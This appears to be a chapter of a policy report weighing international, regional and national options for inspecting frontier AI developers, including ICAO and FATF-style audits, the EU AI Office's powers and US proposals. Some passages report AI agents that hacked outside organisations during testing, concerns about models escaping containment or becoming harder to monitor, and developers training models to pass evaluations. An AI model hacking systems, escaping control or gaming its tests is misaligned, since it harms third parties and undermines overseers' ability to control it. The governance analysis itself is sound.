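Host states object most to foreign inspectors inside their developers' buildings. An international body could avoid this objection by auditing the national authorities that inspect the developers. Its auditors would check whether a country has adequate rules for frontier AI and whether its regulator can enforce them. Governments already accept this kind of scrutiny in civil aviation and in the fight against money laundering.

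### The standard, the certificate and the trade limits

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. To be certified, a country would have to meet a common standard. In the version they sketch, the country's regulator would license every model trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP, every company that trains such models, and every data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A developer would tell the regulator in advance what data, hardware and training procedure it planned to use, and the developer or a third party would assess the risks. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers and would have to account for the chips they bought.

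The organisation's auditors would check that the country had written the standard into law and that its regulator could reliably enforce it. They would not need to see a model, so the regulator would act as a "firewall" between a company's secrets and staff from rival countries. A country too small to build its own regulator could ask the organisation to inspect its companies, but would still have to impose any penalties itself.

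Trade restrictions would give countries a reason to seek certification. Certified countries would refuse products whose supply chain includes AI from an uncertified country. If a carmaker used an uncertified country's model to write its braking software, certified countries could refuse the car as well as the model. They would also stop exporting AI inputs, such as advanced chips, to uncertified countries.

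In the strictest version, a country must adopt these trade limits to be certified. Punishment for a violator would then be automatic, and governments would have to act together to prevent it, whereas normally a government that wants to punish a violator has to persuade others to share the cost. Trager and colleagues note that a similar requirement has worked in parts of maritime regulation, but they concede that if a few key markets left, others might follow until the scheme became voluntary or collapsed.

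The import limit would be hard to apply because a finished product rarely shows which AI model helped to make it, whereas timber certifiers can follow wood from one company to the next. Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would have to change to deal with software. Countries could probably stop an uncertified developer from selling access to its models directly, but do little about products made with those models. Trade law seems a smaller problem, because World Trade Organization agreements allow restrictions for safety and national security, although it is debatable whether those agreements cover AI.

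### What has happened to the idea since 2023

Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to start the process and governments to agree on the organisation's structure within six months. They pointed out that 52 governments negotiated the founding treaty of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in about a month in 1944. Three years after the proposal, governments have not created an AI equivalent, and most work on the idea has been academic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) applies the idea to computing power. Countries would adopt common rules, such as making cloud companies identify their customers, and then review each other's compliance without a formal treaty.

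Researchers have also begun to grade countries from the outside. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts them into tiers, partly by whether they take part in mutual recognition of certificates and review foreign AI services. It relies on searches of public information, which can find a law or an agreement but are much less likely to show whether a regulator enforces it.

The more basic problem is that there is little regulation to certify. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that only the European Union has binding general AI law in all four areas it examines. Japan and Kenya have policies in every area but no binding law. In 2023, Trager and colleagues thought the leading AI countries would probably introduce licensing within a few years. But the American federal process is still voluntary, so an auditor could not honestly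 certify the United States today.

### How ICAO scores a country

ICAO, a UN agency, has audited national aviation regulators since 1999. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* describes the method. Until 2025 auditors worked from a list of 790 questions, each about something a regulator should have or do, and marked each one satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable. The country's score is

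effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100.

A country that satisfies 490 of 700 applicable questions scores 70%. Every question counts equally, so a country could score 90% and still fail on something vital. ICAO partly corrects for this with a separate score for the questions that matter most to safety. It can also declare a "significant safety concern" when a regulator may be unable to oversee its airlines, airports or air traffic control properly. It publishes the scores online, so anyone can compare countries.

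For the 159 countries with results under the current system, the average score rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024, though the improvement was uneven.

| What ICAO assesses | 2014 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 | +4.4 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 | +9.1 |
| Regulator's organisation and funding | 60.8 | 72.6 | +11.8 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 | +14.7 |
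| Guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 | +7.9 |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 | +4.6 |
| Continuing surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 | +4.5 |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 | +2.0 |

Countries improved most at writing aviation regulations and at hiring and training staff. They improved least at making airlines and airports fix the problems inspectors found, which was already among their weakest areas. An AI regulator could likewise meet most of an auditor's requirements without ever stopping a release. A scoring system for AI regulators should therefore give extra weight to enforcement or set a minimum enforcement score for a country to be certified.

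Repeat audits modestly support what the averages show. The country's score rose in 50 cases, by about 21 points on average, and fell in 39, by about 15. Individual countries can improve quickly. Oriental News' *Nigeria records improved aviation safety performance* reports that Nigeria's score rose from 70% in 2023 to 91% in April 2026, subject to ICAO's final validation.

The audits' effect on safety is harder to determine. Since 1999, there have been far fewer fatal accidents than ICAO projects from the best accident rate of the previous 25 years, but ICAO also credits better technology and other safety measures. Trager and colleagues cite a fall in accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. Most of that period came before the audits, so the comparison is better evidence for aviation regulation as a whole than for auditing the regulators.

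ICAO's pace of auditing would be far too slow for AI. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports 20 audits and other activities in 2025, or about one per member every ten years. It also reports seven postponements. Auditors identified 2,862 deficiencies that year and closed 985. The programme's new head wants to explore time limits on old results. An AI certificate would need a time limit from the start, probably of no more than a year.

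### Downgrading a whole country

ICAO publishes its findings but leaves penalties to governments. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses for itself whether other countries' regulators meet ICAO's standards. If a regulator falls short, the FAA can restrict all of that country's airlines, including the well-run ones. China and the European Union have related policies, so a country with a poor regulator can lose access to several of the world's largest aviation markets.

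The FAA downgraded India in January 2014 and restored its rating in April 2015, after India hired more inspectors. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021, which meant Mexican airlines could continue their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. Mexico amended its aviation law before regaining its rating in September 2023. Two cases are too few to show how often downgrades succeed, but both governments had a clear reason to act because their airlines wanted to grow in the American market.

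The partial penalty in Mexico's case would suit AI. Governments would hesitate to ban every product from an uncertified country because a ban would badly hurt customers in their own countries. They could instead keep existing models on sale and refuse new ones until the regulator improved. That threat would be more credible, and it would still be serious because AI models go out of date within a year or two.

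### Peer review and the grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards for combating money laundering and terrorist financing. Its members review each other. Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026) explains that the assessors give each country two sets of ratings. The first covers whether the country has the laws and institutions that the FATF's 40 recommendations require. The second covers how well the system works in practice, rating it high, substantial, moderate or low on each of 11 outcomes.

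These reviews take a lot of work. For Canada's latest one, assessors from six member countries and a regional body spent three weeks in the country, held over 80 sessions and interviewed about 700 people, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada's AML Report Card* (2026). Their report is 400 pages long, and Canada now has three years to address twelve priorities.

The FATF can put a country with serious deficiencies on its "grey list". The country commits to an action plan with deadlines, and the FATF removes it only after a successful visit to check the reforms. Four countries came off the list in October 2026, leaving 18 countries and territories on it, according to Sky News Arabia's *إمارة موناكو و3 دول تخرج من "القائمة الرمادية" لغسل الأموال*. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar are on a separate "black list". National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* stresses that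 the obligations on American banks come from American law, and that grey-listing does not by itself require extra checks on every customer with links to the country. Governments nevertheless want to leave the list. Bulgaria's prime minister said that doing so would help attract investment and make international transfers easier.

Monaco, one of the four, created a new offence to make money laundering easier to prosecute. Its authorities report 28 convictions in 2025, up from three in 2021. The FATF did not list Monaco until 2024, so these figures don't show how much of the increase was due to the listing rather than to earlier pressure.

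Trager and colleagues cite figures showing that compliance with the FATF's 40 recommendations rose across all countries from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. But those ratings mostly measure laws and institutions. In the least developed countries, the FATF rated effectiveness low for 84% of the outcomes it assessed, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. As in aviation, outside review seems better at getting governments to pass laws than to apply them. Trager and colleagues also note that money laundering is hard to measure, which makes the FATF's effect on it uncertain.

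The FATF's report on the United States, published on 1 December 2026, is a better guide to how a powerful country responds. The FATF rated the United States high or substantial on nine of the 11 outcomes and found that it fully or largely met 30 of the 40 recommendations, according to ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026). The FATF still placed the country under enhanced follow-up, with three years to correct its main deficiencies. It gave the country the lowest rating on the transparency of company ownership, according to Pycraft's *FATF US evaluation 2026* (2026).

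The FATF had earlier re-rated the United States on that subject after the country made progress. The American government then exempted American owners and companies formed in the United States from the new reporting rules. The FATF was evidently willing to criticise its most powerful member, which is a point in favour of peer review, but years of review did not stop the government from reversing a reform it had come to dislike. The new three-year deadline may have more effect.

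### What it would save, and what auditors could miss

Certification would need far fewer international experts than direct inspection. ICAO oversees 193 countries with a roster of just over 110 auditors, some of them on short secondments from their governments. If ten auditors spent twelve weeks a year on each of ten countries with significant AI industries, the work would occupy about 27 people full-time. National regulators would still need inspectors and engineers to test the models, so the total staff needed worldwide would be only slightly smaller. But those engineers would work for their own governments, which can more easily clear them to see secrets.

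Host states would also give up less sovereignty, since no foreigner would have to enter a developer's premises. But the auditors would depend on what the regulator showed them. They could read its procedures and interview its staff, but they could not easily tell whether it had missed a dangerous ability in a model. They could learn more by watching some national inspections, or by giving the regulator a proficiency test like those the OPCW's laboratories must pass.

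The international body may also need information that governments want to keep secret in order to set the standard. The computing threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient, but a government whose companies had found a more efficient method might not want to disclose it. Trager and colleagues suggest borrowing the IAEA's methods for handling intelligence, such as limiting sensitive information to a few trusted staff, but they expect states to withhold some of it anyway.

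If a regulator is merely weak, certification could help a great deal. Auditors can identify missing powers or skills, and the organisation can send experts to help. After a 2016 audit, ICAO sent specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States to help Kyrgyzstan.

Regulatory capture is harder for auditors to detect. The FAA, one of the world's most experienced aviation regulators, let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people, and China grounded the model before the FAA did. Auditors who checked the FAA's laws, staffing and procedures would probably have rated it highly. A frontier AI regulator would be at similar risk of capture because it would depend on a few companies for much of its technical knowledge.

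The regulator may also have its own interest in the result. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) describes China's private AI firms as effectively subordinate to state objectives, and the American government as moving towards more influence over its own firms. A government that wants its companies to beat foreign rivals has a reason to tell its regulator to be lenient. Auditors of an AI regulator would be one step further from the facts than the IAEA's inspectors were in Iraq, because they would be checking a government's account of what a company had told it.

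Refusing to certify a national regulator would be harder in frontier AI than in aviation because the AI industry is so concentrated. Almost every country has airlines that fly abroad and receives other countries' airlines, so downgrading an aviation regulator is fairly ordinary. In frontier AI, only the American and Chinese certificates would matter much, and refusing either would cause a diplomatic crisis. Most other certificates would go to countries with no frontier developers to regulate.

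### Whether market access would move a large country

Trager and colleagues propose using market access to persuade unwilling host states. A country outside the scheme would lose customers and imports, so every country would have a reason to join and stay. This is plausible for a country like Canada or Israel, whose AI companies need foreign customers and foreign chips. Such a country would be badly hurt by losing its certificate and could keep it fairly easily.

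It is much less plausible for the United States. The FAA's downgrades work because other countries' airlines want to land at American airports. With AI, the countries imposing the penalty would depend on the uncertified country, which would supply many of the best models. If the European Union and Japan refused American AI, American developers would lose a lot of revenue, but European and Japanese companies would lose tools that their American competitors could still use. According to figures reproduced by Trager and colleagues, the United States had $47 billion of private AI investment in 2022, more than the next fourteen countries together. Export limits would be no more effective, for the same reason that Belfield's chip penalty would hardly work on the United States.

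China's large home market would also protect its developers, and because China already faces American chip controls, being refused a certificate would hurt it less than it would hurt most countries. Neither government is likely to rebuild its regulation of a strategic industry to please foreign auditors. If either stayed out, the cascade that Trager and colleagues fear could begin before the scheme had properly started.

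Market access would probably work better on the companies. A developer that earns much of its revenue abroad might accept an outside inspection as a condition of selling there, even if its own government refused to take part. Trager and colleagues mention tying imports to inspections of individual companies, but warn that this would be controversial and could make a country's certificate less valuable. It would also bring back the problem certification was supposed to avoid, because a foreign inspector would again need access to the company's models.

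## Giving the job to a regional body

The European Union already makes inspection a condition of selling AI there. Its AI Act, agreed in 2024, covers any company that offers a general-purpose model to Europeans, wherever it is based. The European Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. Every provider must document its models, and providers of the most advanced models must also test them for large-scale dangers, reduce those dangers, protect the models against cyberattack and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

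### The AI Office's four powers

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider for the documents the Act requires and for anything else it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the system, since the AI Office cannot judge a company it knows nothing about. But a company can only report what it knows, and the Commission may have trouble noticing what it leaves out.

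Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of member states. It can do so if the documents are not enough to determine whether the company complies, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt a risk investigation by issuing an alert. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations, and it can demand access to the model through an API (the interface that customers' software uses) or other technical means, including source code.

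The Act does not specify how deep this access goes. The Commission settled that in July with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which lets evaluators get all the access the company's own employees have. A demand can cover the model's weights, the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change its state while it runs, which amounts to white-box access. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the company could record the evaluators' questions and train its next model to pass the test.

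When it appoints an expert, the Commission must consider shared ownership or staff and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract counts against an expert but does not automatically exclude them. The company may object to an expert if it gives reasons, but it has no veto. It therefore has less influence over who inspects it than Iran has with the IAEA.

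Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation expressly lets inspectors enter a developer's offices or question its staff, although the EU's law on online platforms does give the Commission a right to inspect premises. The omission matters most for inspecting a developer's governance and security, because an evaluator with complete access to a model could still miss that engineers routinely ignore the rules for containing it.

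Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to reduce a risk, to restrict sales of a model or to withdraw it. The article also lets the Commission order compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which mostly concern documentation and legal representation, but oddly omits Article 55, which contains the extra duties for the most advanced models. To order better containment, the Commission apparently has to evaluate the model first and find a serious, substantiated concern, or go straight to restricting sales. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets it take interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, on a provisional finding that the company broke the rules.

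Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could pay up to €1.5 billion for breaking the rules, withholding information or refusing access. The company gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

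### What the AI Office has done since August

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where these dialogues are not enough.

The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives the date as 24 August (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part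 in the dialogues. The recipients included Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

In October the inquiry narrowed to the summer's breaches. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's account of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

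The Commission sent the two companies further questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents had happened, which ones affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also reports her saying that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. If she is right, more questions will not be enough, and somebody will have to examine the agents' logs.

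By early December the Commission had apparently not announced a compulsory evaluation, a corrective measure or a fine under these powers. It is preparing for evaluations by building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and has appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened a channel for whistleblowers. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urge the Commission to use all its powers. They point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Four months is too short to call the enforcement weak, but so far it has been conducted by correspondence.

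### Models that never reach the European market

The EU has authority over a foreign developer because the developer places a model on the EU market. Article 3 of the Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, whether for payment or free of charge. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI's agents were still in testing when they broke into Hugging Face, so the EU's first big case depends on how far this exclusion extends.

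Some lawyers think the exemption puts testing out of reach, and four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, complain that the rules leave the testing phase uncovered. The Commission disagrees, up to a point. One official said that it would not apply the Act during testing, but that the Act would become applicable if a model escaped and affected the EU market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, gave much the same answer in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

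A court might accept this reading, but it is a poor basis for inspection because the Commission would gain authority over a test environment only after the environment had failed. The main purpose of inspecting a test environment is to find the weakness before that happens.

The Act covers some of what happens before a model's release. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and once a model is on sale, the Commission can ask how the company tested it. The hardest case is a model that a company in California uses only for its own research and never sells. The Act's preamble suggests that the duties do not apply to a developer's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and if nobody's rights are affected. The meaning of "essential" is unclear. An internal model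 that wrote most of the code for a product sold in Europe might count, while one that only suggested research ideas probably would not.

The EU could close much of this gap by requiring any developer that sells a model in Europe to report on the containment of all its frontier models, including unreleased ones. That would almost certainly need new legislation. It would also give developers a slightly stronger reason to stay out of the European market, though few would give up so many customers to avoid reporting.

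### Two regional nuclear inspectorates

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, shows how much power neighbours can give a shared inspector. Six countries founded it by treaty in 1957, twelve years after a war in which most of them had fought each other. Its inspectors, who work for the Commission, have access at all times to the places, data and people involved with civil nuclear material. If a plant's operator refuses an inspection, the Commission can ask the president of the Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and get approval afterwards.

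In 1990, the Commission penalized a German fuel manufacturer for mistakenly sending nuclear material to the United States, placing the company under outside administration for four months. Euratom's inspectors also have a right to enter civilian plants in France, a nuclear-armed state where the IAEA can visit only what the government offers. Members accepted these powers partly because they already shared a court, and partly because each gained the same view of the others' plants.

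Other countries were less easily satisfied. During the negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, the Soviet Union objected that the Euratom countries would in effect be inspecting themselves. An agreement that took effect in 1977 therefore required the IAEA to verify Euratom's findings and draw its own conclusions. For years the two bodies sent inspectors to the same plants to do much of the same work. They agreed only in 1992 to share equipment and, where possible, to have one inspector do each job for both.

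An international AI authority should settle this division of labour before it starts work. If the AI Office and Britain's AISI both wanted to test a model for hacking ability, they could run one test together and analyse the raw results separately. The developer would have to give access to its model only once, and neither body would have to rely on the other's judgement.

Argentina and Brazil started with much less trust. Each had secretly developed the means to enrich uranium, and neither belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After both countries returned to civilian rule, their presidents began visiting each other's nuclear sites, and in 1991 the two governments created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Inspectors from each country check the other's plants. Most keep their regular jobs in nuclear institutions at home and join ABACC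 for individual missions, so a small agency can use people with current knowledge. An AI inspectorate that cannot match the companies' salaries could try a similar arrangement.

Two neighbours might also agree to overlook each other's violations. Since 1994 the IAEA has inspected alongside ABACC under an agreement among Brazil, Argentina and the two agencies. The agencies share equipment but reach separate conclusions. The duplication is worth paying for because governments elsewhere have little reason to rely on ABACC alone. Disputes can still arise, as in 2004, when Brazil cited commercial secrets and refused to let the IAEA see all of the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant. The two sides settled on a partial view.

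ABACC suggests that rivals can build trust through inspection without having much of it first. It would be a useful model if the United States and China agreed to inspect each other, because it has a permanent joint staff, which the mutual visits between Washington and Moscow lacked. However, Argentina and Brazil had nuclear programmes of similar size, and neither had a bomb. Their new civilian governments also had a reason to welcome inspectors that American and Chinese leaders have no equivalent of, because they wanted more control over what their armed forces were doing.

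| | AI Office | Euratom | ABACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it inspects | General-purpose models on the EU market | Civil nuclear material in member states | All nuclear material in Argentina and Brazil |
| Where most of it is | Outside the region | Inside the region | Inside the region |
| Inspectors | Commission staff and appointed experts | Commission staff | Nationals of the other country |
| Right to enter premises | None stated for evaluations of models | Yes, with a court order if refused | Yes, by treaty |
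| Strongest sanction | Removal from the market | Withdrawal of the nuclear material | The other country can suspend or end the agreement |

The second row is the main reason to be cautious about the analogy. Euratom and ABACC inspect plants in countries that agreed to be inspected. The AI Office would be in a similar position with Mistral AI in France or a data centre in Finland, but not with most frontier developers.

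### Inspecting other people's companies

American critics can fairly complain that the EU is inspecting foreign companies. A region with few frontier developers loses little revenue when its rules slow developers down, so it may demand more caution of foreign companies than it would of its own. The EU also has an interest in the outcome because it wants European AI companies to grow. Virkkunen's job includes both enforcing the rules on American developers and promoting Europe's "tech sovereignty", which makes it harder to present her office as neutral.

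The EU can reply that it is protecting its own market and residents, which Article 1 of the Act gives as its purpose. Governments commonly inspect foreign producers of other dangerous products. The US Food and Drug Administration inspects foreign factories that make medicines for Americans, and can block imports from those that refuse. The US government therefore has little basis to object in principle when the EU does the same with AI models. Excessive caution would also hurt Europeans, since they may get a model late or not at all.

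This reply is convincing for models on sale in Europe but weaker for a model kept inside a Californian laboratory, where the EU has to base its claim on the harm Europeans might suffer if the model escaped. That harm is no longer hypothetical, since the open letter to EU leaders refers to attacks on European computer systems in this year's incidents. But any country with a computer network could make the same claim, and a developer could not reasonably admit inspectors from all of them. An international body would therefore be a more legitimate inspector of unreleased models than a regional one.

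The AI Office also has strengths on legitimacy. EU members consented to its powers through an ordinary law, companies can defend themselves before an independent court, and it has sent requests to both Chinese and American firms. A third country might well believe a European finding about an American model more readily than an American one. The US government probably would not, and it already resents the EU's investigations of American technology companies.

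The office has made a reasonable start on expertise. About 40 of its staff worked on AI safety before the enforcement powers took effect, according to Agence Europe, roughly half the total staff of the smallest inspectorate estimated earlier. It can also call on a scientific panel of 60 experts, with no more than three from any one country, according to the European Commission. Benifei and other critics want far more technical staff. They are probably right, because most panel members have university jobs and cannot spend months testing every major model.

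Access to models is the regional option's greatest strength on paper, but also its least certain feature in practice. The EU needed months to get Anthropic's Mythos model for testing because of American export controls, and an EU official admitted to AFP that this could happen again. Mandatory access rights do not solve the problem. If the Commission demanded a model's weights and the American government prohibited their export, the developer would have to break either EU or American law. If it obeyed American law, the Commission could fine it but would still not have the weights.

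A large fine is a more believable threat than removing the model from the market, which would hurt European businesses too. This is especially true when a company has withheld documents by its own choice and not on its government's orders. Market access therefore gives a region a good basis for demanding records and testing models on sale, but much less leverage over what happens inside a foreign developer before release, unless the host state cooperates.

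## Giving the job to a national government

National governments are the only candidates that have taken frontier models away from users. In spring 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. Anthropic had to switch off two models everywhere because of the American directive of June 2026. Many governments can close their own market to a company, but only the host state can stop it from operating.

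### What a government can do that others cannot

A government can make a company hand over evidence and can punish it for lying. In 2023 President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, ending the requirement after less than 15 months. A requirement set by statute would be harder to remove, since no president could repeal it alone.

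Governments also hold secrets that some tests depend on. An evaluator who asks a model how to build a nuclear weapon has to know the right answer to judge whether the reply is dangerous or just wrong, and American law restricts that knowledge to people with the right clearance. A bill called the ATOMIC Act would therefore give this testing to the Energy Department's national laboratories. Developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years would have to give the laboratories secure access, according to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*. Intelligence agencies can also brief an inspector on who is trying to steal a company's weights and how, so that the inspector can check the right defences. A private auditor or an international agency would rarely get such a briefing.

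A government needs legal authority to order a halt, and the United States has no law written for dangerous models. The June directive used export controls, which are meant to keep technology from foreigners.

### What AISI and CAISI do now

Britain's AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No Act of Parliament gives it powers, so it cannot demand a model or delay a release. Developers voluntarily let it test their models, often before public release. Its evaluators check whether a model can help with biological or chemical weapons, how well it can hack, whether it shows signs that it could escape human control, and whether its safeguards are weak. AISI publishes some of the results and its testing software, so outsiders can repeat part of its work.

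An advantage of the voluntary arrangement is that a company risks no fine, so it has less reason to hide a problem from AISI. But a developer that dislikes what AISI published about its last model can refuse to share the next one. This does not seem to have stopped AISI from publishing criticism so far, since it reports serious gaps in the safeguards of every model it has tested.

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the US Commerce Department, and cannot compel anyone either. CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* reported in May that CAISI reviews models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. It has also published evaluations of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's in 2025. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants CAISI to lead on mandatory requirements,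 with a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department.

The administration has taken a different approach. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former member of Trump's White House staff, cites reports that CAISI's staff were under a stop-work order for much of the spring and could not even talk to other agencies. At the time, Anthropic's Mythos had just alarmed Washington about AI hacking.

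### The secret framework and the October demand

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and computer networks. A group led by the NSA had to design a framework under which developers would give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The order describes the framework as voluntary. A classified benchmark of hacking ability determines which models it covers, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026).

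The White House finalised its framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it by September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain it, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

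Some secrecy makes sense, since developers should not see the test questions in advance. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable but wants published thresholds and deadlines. She points out that export rules have long publicly stated which encryption strengths they cover, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. The same approach would work for frontier AI. A developer would know whether it faced a review and how long the review could last, without learning anything that would help it cheat.

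Hyperdimensional argues that the order created a de facto licensing system, in which the answer would always be no because nobody had defined a safe model. The claim about licensing looks right, since OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. The claim that the answer would always be no was too pessimistic. De Mooy says the restricted rollout lasted two weeks, and Anthropic's models also came back. But officials still decided each case without a published standard, so a company could not know in advance what would satisfy them.

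Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* suggests that the secrecy hides very little, because the government has no reliable way to certify a model as safe. On this view, the real use of early access is to give the government a head start in cyber attack and defence. If so, the process is only partly an inspection, because it mainly shows the government what a model can do and need not end in a judgement on the company.

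On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) treats this as a sign that Trump's opposition to binding requirements may be shifting. It is unclear what would happen to a company that failed to report an incident.

### What Congress is considering

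The FRONTIER Act is the most developed of several bills that would replace this arrangement with law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives in July with four co-sponsors. A new under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to assess AI companies, and the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. AI companies would have to report incidents within 72 hours, and a public register would list large developers, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

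Senators have discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a company takes reasonable care, and send in government auditors to test its products. Courts might have a role if the government wanted to block a release, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Going to court would be slower than an order from an official, but a foreign government would probably trust the decision more if both sides had argued their case before a judge.

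*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes closer inspection. The document lists no author, sponsor or organisation, so its level of support is hard to judge. The framework has three parts.

- **A hazard scale.** NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define levels of danger and the safeguards for each, much as biosafety levels do for laboratories that handle germs. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish it within six months.
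- **Resident examiners.** Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards while the company was still building a model.
- **Accountability for military AI.** Contractors would have to test models before deployment and disclose known risks. A company that knowingly hid a serious risk could be liable for the harm.

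The examiners are modeled on bank supervision. The largest American banks have federal examiners who work on one bank full-time, read its internal documents and question its managers long before anything fails. Nuclear power plants have resident inspectors too. Resident examiners would suit frontier AI well, since they could have looked at the test environments that failed in 2026 while the tests were running.

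Bank supervision also shows how the arrangement can fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it. They had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them. The November proposal could repeat this mistake because it spells out consequences only for military AI. An examiner who found poor containment around a civilian model would have no stated power to stop the work. The FRONTIER Act has nearly the opposite weakness. It includes a strong power to halt development but relies on private assessors, who might not find the problems that would justify using it. A law that combined the November proposal's examiners with the FRONTIER Act's power to halt development would be better than either.

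| | Who would inspect | What they could reach | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (in force) | A group led by the NSA | Models before wider release, if the developer agrees | No formal power in a voluntary process |
| FRONTIER Act | Private assessors with a federal licence | Company practices and responses to risk | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risk |
| Senate talks | Government auditors | Evidence of reasonable care, and the products | Possibly, through the courts |
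| November proposal | Resident federal examiners | All facilities and models, during development | None stated for civilian models |

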